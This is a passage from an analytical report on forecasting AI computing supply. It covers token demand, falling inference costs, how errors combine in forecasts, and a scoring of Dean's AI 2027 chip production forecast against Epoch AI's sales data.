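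Growth in token counts may therefore come partly from agents repeating themselves. Nvidia cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In that data, the average prompt grew about fourfold, and a single agent request used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. If agents' share of traffic is growing, tenfold growth in tokens could require much less than ten times the computing power.

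The tenfold figure also counts tokens that companies served. They can't have served more than their chips could produce, so if hardware capacity grew only 3.4-fold, the rest of the growth must have come from using idle chips, caching, better software or smaller models. Comparing the tenfold figure with 3.4-fold growth in capacity for one fixed model leaves out these improvements. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and expects smaller models to take over today's uses.

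Studies disagree about how fast AI is getting cheaper:

- Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year.
- Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a drop of 5- to 10-fold a year for benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.
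- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that token prices adjusted for quality fell by about half each year, but that the cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens.

The Roodman and Bye figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Many buyers don't, which may explain part of the gap between this figure and Zhu's. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original figure.

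A forecaster shouldn't multiply growth in chip supply by any of these rates. As Thompson notes, prices fall partly because companies compete and hardware improves, so multiplying the two would count better chips twice. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. If the computing power needed per task falls to a third and people do five times as many tasks, total demand for computing power rises by two-thirds.

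The choice of model can affect inference capacity more than the number of chips does. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

Prices would also respond to a shortage. If customers want *k* times as many tokens as companies can supply, the price has to rise by a factor of about:

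*k*^(1/ε)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises 1%. If demand at today's prices grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, *k* grows 2.9-fold a year. Prices would have to nearly triple every year with an elasticity of 1, or rise 1.7-fold with an elasticity of 2. Few customers could pay such increases for long. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and to be used mainly for valuable work such as coding, while most people use smaller ones.

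## How large the errors are, and how past forecasts fared

A forecast of computing power multiplies several uncertain numbers, so an error in any of them carries through to the result. Forecasters usually measure these errors on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. A log error of 0.10 is roughly 10%, and one of 0.20 is roughly 20%.

### How errors combine

Suppose a forecaster converts packaging capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), and the inputs have these typical errors (standard deviations of the logarithm):

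- wafers that TSMC processes in the year: 0.15
- share of those wafers that carry accelerators: 0.10
- packages per wafer: 0.10
- speed per package: 0.20

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total error is:

√(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.287

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which here is a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.287), or about 1.6. A central forecast of 10 million H100e would therefore have a 90% range of 6.2 to 16 million.

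Because the formula squares each error, the largest one matters most. Knowing the speed per package exactly would narrow the range from a factor of 1.6 to 1.4, while knowing the packages per wafer exactly would narrow it only to 1.56.

The factor of 1.6 is probably too small, because the errors often have a common cause. If a new accelerator is late, for example, fewer wafers go to accelerators and the average package is slower. An export ban or a fall in demand can also affect several inputs at once. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 2.1, and with a correlation of 1 it would be 2.5.

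Some errors offset each other. If packages turn out larger than expected, fewer fit on a wafer but each one is faster. If the errors in packages per wafer and speed per package had a correlation of −0.5, and the other errors were independent, the factor would drop to 1.5. This is another reason to estimate computing power per wafer directly.

### Why several sources may be only one

Averaging several analysts' estimates reduces error only if the analysts know different things. If *n* estimates are equally good and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent estimates:

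*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide as much information as 1.2 independent analysts, and if all five repeat one leak from an equipment supplier, they provide only as much as one.

Packaging forecasts are especially vulnerable to errors in a shared source. All four of Epoch AI's year-end capacity figures, for 2023 to 2026, rely at least partly on Nenni's series. The earlier estimates of 645,000 packaging wafers from the capacity figures and 644,000 from Nvidia's estimated share both start from that series, so their close match only confirms the arithmetic. The 8% gap between Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's counts of N3 wafers is more informative. Epoch AI worked backwards from revenue, so the two counts are probably at least partly independent.

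Whole forecasts can share sources too. *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, predicts that growth in AI compute will slow sharply. Its compute forecast draws heavily on the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, and follows the group's newer, unpublished work. It also builds on Dylan Patel's estimate of how many chips EUV machines can make. If the AI Futures Project publishes a similar slowdown, the two forecasts shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

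### Why growth dominates at long range

An error in the starting level stays the same size in percentage terms, but an error in the growth rate compounds. Epoch AI's 2024 projection for 2030 allowed chip production to grow by anywhere from 30% to 100% a year. After one year, the higher rate gives 1.5 times as many chips as the lower one. After six years it gives 13 times as many:

(2.0 ÷ 1.3)⁶ ≈ 13

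The next table adds a growth error of 0.2 a year to the starting error of 0.287. It gives the factor by which a 90% range extends in each direction.

| Years ahead | Growth errors are independent each year | The same growth error repeats every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Reality is probably somewhere between the two columns. A delayed product might affect only one year, but a mistaken belief about how fast TSMC can build fabs would affect every year until the forecaster noticed it.

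The forecast in *Europe 2031* depends much more on the assumed growth rate than on the starting figure. It starts from about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the beginning of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would give more than 1,500 gigawatts, but the scenario assumes that annual growth falls to 1.25-fold by 2031 and arrives at about 370 gigawatts. A 10% error in the starting figure would change either total by only 10%.

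The world's EUV machines could in theory produce chips for 780–870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards, and the scenario describes its 370 gigawatts as well within that limit. Adding 340 gigawatts to the existing 30 would take 39–44% of the machines' capacity, which makers of phone chips and memory also need. The forecast is therefore feasible only if AI gets that share, and the scenario assumes AI could get half.

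### What a simulation leaves out

Monte Carlo sampling, the repeated random draws described earlier, can also handle skewed errors, which are awkward to calculate by hand. Epoch AI's chip component model makes 10,000 draws and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% range. More draws would give a smoother range but add no information about the chip industry.

The draws vary only the numbers the forecaster treated as uncertain. They usually leave out a war or blockade around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes an October 2026 report that models a Taiwan shock separately by tracing chips through the economy. The report estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US.

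Suppose the chance of such a crisis were 3% a year (an invented figure), or about 14% over five years. A true 90% range leaves only 5% of outcomes below its lower end, so the lower end would have to fall among the crisis outcomes, where output might be close to zero. A range that leaves out the crisis can still be useful, but only as a forecast that assumes no crisis happens.

Design changes cause similar problems. A simulation that varied HBM output but fixed every Rubin Ultra at 12-layer stacks would not account for a switch to 8 layers. That switch could raise the number of GPUs by half from the same DRAM output.

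A simulation can also repeat the same mistake in every draw. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 volume from about 2.5 million chips to the 1.4 million that Amazon had disclosed, a factor of 1.8. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only 5%, because it now assumed that Google had moved to new generations faster. For comparison, most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales data extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

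### The AI 2027 production forecast

The most detailed supply-based forecast that is old enough to score is the one that Dean published in April 2025. It started with the three inputs:

1. Packaging capacity and HBM production had each grown about 2.5-fold in 2024. Suppliers' plans and expectations pointed to growth of about 1.6-fold a year after that, but Dean expected both to grow twofold.
2. Dean then divided by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing, such as lower packaging yields and taller HBM stacks. This gave growth of about 1.65-fold a year in chip production, measured by silicon area.
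3. Logic wafers wouldn't limit production before the end of 2027.
4. Each unit of silicon area would become 1.35 times as fast every year.

These rates combine to give the 2.25-fold yearly growth in computing power mentioned at the start. Dean's table has slightly different growth from year to year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made, in H100-size dies | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
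| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e made | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| H100e available at the end of the year | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The speed for 2027 is slightly above the 1.35-fold trend because Dean expected AI companies to automate some chip design and produce specialised inference chips. This raises the 2027 result by only about 9%, so most of the production forecast doesn't depend on the scenario's predictions about AI progress.

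### Was the level right?

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so Dean's forecast of 18 million was 10% too low. That is good but not astonishing for a forecast made only nine months ahead, and the size of the error depends on the definition used.

Epoch AI's January 2026 table undercounts the total because its data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete. It includes Nvidia's sales only to 26 October and Google's only to 2 November, and has no AMD sales for the quarter. The table's rows add up to 18.1 million H100e, which would make the forecast look perfect. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a later chart of shipments, puts the full quarter at about 4.5 million H100e instead of the table's 1.5 million. Using the full quarter and subtracting the Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI later removed gives a total between 20 and 21 million.

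The two sources also define an H100e slightly differently. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists total processing performance, the measure Dean uses, at 60,000 for the B300 and 15,800 for the H200. One B300 therefore equals 3.8 H100e under a literal reading of Dean's definition, compared with 2.5 in Epoch AI's data. For the 1.5 million B300s sold by the end of 2025, the literal reading gives 1.9 million more H100e.

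Dean also excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. By Epoch AI's conversions, this rule would remove Nvidia's H20, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium, which together account for about 0.9 million H100e. The two corrections largely cancel out, leaving a total of about 21 million.

A bigger question is what "available" means. Dean's stock of chips grows by 9.5 million in 2025, less than the 11 million produced, which suggests some allowance for retired or uninstalled chips. The next table compares the forecast of 18 million with four possible versions of the outcome.

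| Definition | H100e at the end of 2025 | Error in Dean's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, Epoch AI's definition | 20 million | 10% too low |
| Chips sold, Dean's definition | 21 million | 14% too low |
| Chips running, one quarter after sale | 16 million | 12% too high |
| Chips running, two quarters after sale | 12 million | 50% too high |

So whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on the definition used. The rest of this comparison uses chips sold, because that is the fairest comparison for a forecast based on factory output.

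The forecast was much less accurate on electricity. Dean estimated that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, while *Europe 2031* puts their capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The two figures may count different facilities, but one is about twice the other. Dean's compute figure was close, so the main error was probably in the power needed per H100e, which Dean put at 750 watts.

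Errors were also larger for individual companies. Adding Dean's projected gains for 2025 to the 2024 figures gives 2.7 million H100e for Meta, compared with Epoch AI's end-of-2025 estimate of 2.3 million. The same calculation gives 4.0 million for Google, compared with about 5 million, and 1.5 million for xAI, compared with 0.6–0.7 million. The xAI projection relied on an announcement that the company would spend around $30 billion on AI servers. A world total is easier to forecast than one company's share because overestimates for some companies and underestimates for others cancel out.

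Dean forecast that the leading AI company would use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025, which was close to Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. Those estimates rise from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million over the year, which gives an average of about 0.9 million if growth was steadily exponential.

### Was the growth right?

Dean's stock grew 2.1-fold in 2025, while Epoch AI's grew 2.9-fold. The forecast came out close only because it started from a stock that was 23% too high (8.5 million instead of 6.9 million) and then grew too slowly:

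1.23 × 0.73 ≈ 0.90

Here 1.23 is Dean's starting stock divided by Epoch AI's, and 0.73 is Dean's growth divided by Epoch AI's.

The high starting stock comes from Dean's estimate for 2023. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e that year, close to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's data, but assumed that Nvidia had only 60% of the market. That left 0.8 million for everyone else, mostly Google, while Epoch AI's figure for Google is 0.2 million. Epoch AI's 2023 data leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so the true total was somewhat higher than its 1.3 million, but probably lower than Dean's 2 million.

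Overestimating the starting stock also makes growth look slower, because the same new chips add a smaller percentage. Dean forecast that production would grow 2.2-fold in 2025. Applied to Epoch AI's figures for 2024, that growth would have brought the stock to 18.6 million, a 2.7-fold increase. Most of the apparent error in stock growth therefore comes from the starting point. Production actually grew about 2.5-fold, compared with the forecast of 2.2-fold.

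Epoch AI's sales figures also allow a rough test of the two factors behind that growth, at least for Nvidia. If each Blackwell counts as two large dies and each older chip as one, Nvidia sold about 4.0 million dies in 2024 and about 7.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure assumes that nearly all the chips it sold in the last quarter were Blackwells.

| Growth from 2024 to 2025 | Dean's rate | Nvidia |
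|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 1.65-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Speed per unit of area | 1.35-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Computing power | about 2.25-fold | 2.7-fold |

Dean was nearly right about chip speed but too cautious about production, apparently because of the deduction for difficulty. By the earlier estimates, total packaging capacity over the year grew 2.1-fold in 2025 and HBM revenue grew 1.9-fold, both close to Dean's twofold growth before the deduction. Blackwell's larger packages meant fewer packages per wafer, but each wafer carried slightly more logic silicon than before. The deduction could still prove right later, because packages of 5.5 reticles or more carry less logic silicon per wafer.

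The result for 2026 isn't known yet, but Dean's figure of 40 million H100e looks too low. Reaching it would take sales of only 20 million this year, about 1.5 times the 13 million sold in 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would mean sales of 32 million and a total of 52 million, making Dean's forecast 23% too low. At twofold growth, it would be 13% too low. The computing power of Google's chips has kept up the 2.5-fold pace, rising from about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to 2 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

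If 52 million is right, 1.5-fold growth in yearly sales next year would be enough for the total to reach Dean's 100 million by the end of 2027.

### Was the binding input right?

Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit production, and in 2025 they did. The forecast was also close on AI's share of advanced logic. It put AI's share of TSMC's N5 and N3 production at no more than 3% in 2023, and doubling that twice gives 12% in 2025, which is about what Epoch AI estimated.

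Dean considered wafers "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the next three years, but within a year Chiam and colleagues described N3 wafers as the main bottleneck. The mistake came from adding N5 and N3 capacity together. Dean expected Rubin to use N3, so a forecaster could have anticipated the problem in April 2025 by comparing Rubin's needs with N3 capacity alone.

So far, this error has done little harm to the forecast of total computing power. Nvidia kept making Blackwells on the N5 family, and supply still grew faster than Dean expected. The same error would have been serious in a forecast of how many Rubins Nvidia could ship in 2026. A forecast can therefore predict the total well while misidentifying the binding input, especially when the industry can keep selling the previous generation.

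Epoch AI made a similar judgement in its 2024 projection for 2030, which based growth in chip production on packaging and HBM. The projection can't be scored until 2030. The shortage of N3 wafers in 2026 counts against the view that logic wafers would stay plentiful throughout the period, but TSMC's new N3 and N2 fabs could make them plentiful again for part of it.

### Forecasts of packaging capacity

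Nenni's forecast of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 matched the later estimate of 70,000 wafers a month, but the forecasts for the end of 2026 have been less accurate. The next table compares them with the current estimate of 130,000. Figures in the rows marked "from growth rate" were calculated by applying the growth rate to the capacity at the end of 2024, 37,500 wafers a month.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Wafers per month | Difference from 130,000 |
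|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, mid-2025 | 88,000 | −32% |
| Epoch AI's range | 90,000–110,000 | −31% to −15% |
| TSMC's plans as Dean reported them (from growth rate, 1.6-fold) | 96,000 | −26% |
| Dean before the deduction for difficulty (from growth rate, twofold) | 150,000 | +15% |

Dean's undiscounted rate was the only forecast that was too high, and it tied for the smallest error. The others followed plans that TSMC later expanded. Epoch AI's range was too narrow, since even its upper figure is below the investors' current range of 120,000–140,000.

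These scores compare early estimates with late ones, because TSMC has never published the true number. If both sets of estimates come from the same few supply-chain contacts, both could contain the same error. Nenni's success for 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Two broader forecasts

In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that the data-centre industry could grow by at most 40% a year. The 2.9-fold growth in the world's stock of AI compute in 2025 doesn't contradict this limit, because the limit covers all data centres, most of which weren't built for AI, and because chips deliver more computing power per watt each year.

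Suppose AI takes a fifth of the industry's capacity and doubles in a year, while the rest grows 10%. The whole industry then grows 28%. AI would have to start with a third of the total for its doubling to push industry growth to the 40% ceiling. That ceiling applies to the industry's total capacity, so a forecaster who applied it to AI chips alone would have predicted 1.4-fold growth in a year when they doubled.

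In 2024 the BCG Henderson Institute, a research group within Boston Consulting Group, argued against expecting AI computing power to be scarce. That was wrong for 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production has become a binding constraint on new AI compute and reports that demand has outpaced many chip manufacturers' forecasts. Supply had grown very quickly since 2024, but demand grew faster, so a correct forecast of supply alone would not have predicted the shortage. The institute could still be right about a later year if new factories add enough supply.

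### Would a plain trend have done better?

A supply model takes much more work than extending a trend line, so it should be more accurate or explain something the trend line can't. Around the time of Dean's forecast, a forecaster could have used Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The next table applies that rate to two starting points. The last row instead repeats the growth in yearly sales from 2023 to 2024, which was 3.1-fold for Nvidia and Google, the only companies with data for both years.

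| Method | H100e at the end of 2025 | Difference from 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's supply forecast | 18 million | −10% |
| 2.3-fold trend from Dean's starting stock | 19.6 million | −2% |
| 2.3-fold trend from Epoch AI's starting stock | 15.8 million | −21% |
| 2024's sales growth repeated, from Epoch AI's figures | 23.6 million | +18% |

The trend from Dean's starting stock did best, but only because the high starting stock made up for slow growth, as in Dean's own forecast. The last two rows use better sales data, which Epoch AI hadn't yet published in April 2025. Those two trends would have missed by more than Dean did, in opposite directions. One year of results can't show which method is most accurate, especially since the best two differ by 8 percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in the true total.

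For packaging, the choice of period matters even more. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024. Repeating that growth would have given 97,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 39% more than the later estimate, and about 250,000 at the end of 2026. Nenni's forecast for 2025 was much closer. Growth slowed to about 1.9-fold during 2025, and repeating that rate gives 131,000 for the end of 2026. This is almost exactly the current estimate, and the trade forecasts from 2025 were much further off.

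Dean's supply model had one advantage over a trend in total compute, because it identified packaging and HBM as the inputs to watch. It also predicts that growth will slow after 2027. A fixed trend can't predict a slowdown, so this could be a second advantage, but the prediction is still untested.

### How few cases there are

This record consists of one full production forecast that can be checked for one completed year, packaging estimates for two year-ends, and a few judgements about scarcity. Dean's table gives single figures without ranges, so nobody can test whether its uncertainty was realistic. Even a 90% range that contained the outcome would be weak evidence of realistic uncertainty, because a forecaster whose 90% ranges were right only half the time would still have a 50% chance of being right in a single test.

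The cases aren't independent. Nearly all the supply forecasts that missed were too low, probably for the same reason: demand for AI surprised the whole industry, and suppliers expanded beyond their plans. All of these forecasts come from a boom. If demand fell, suppliers might cancel plans and forecasts would probably be too high, so it would be a mistake to add 20% to the next forecast to correct for past misses.
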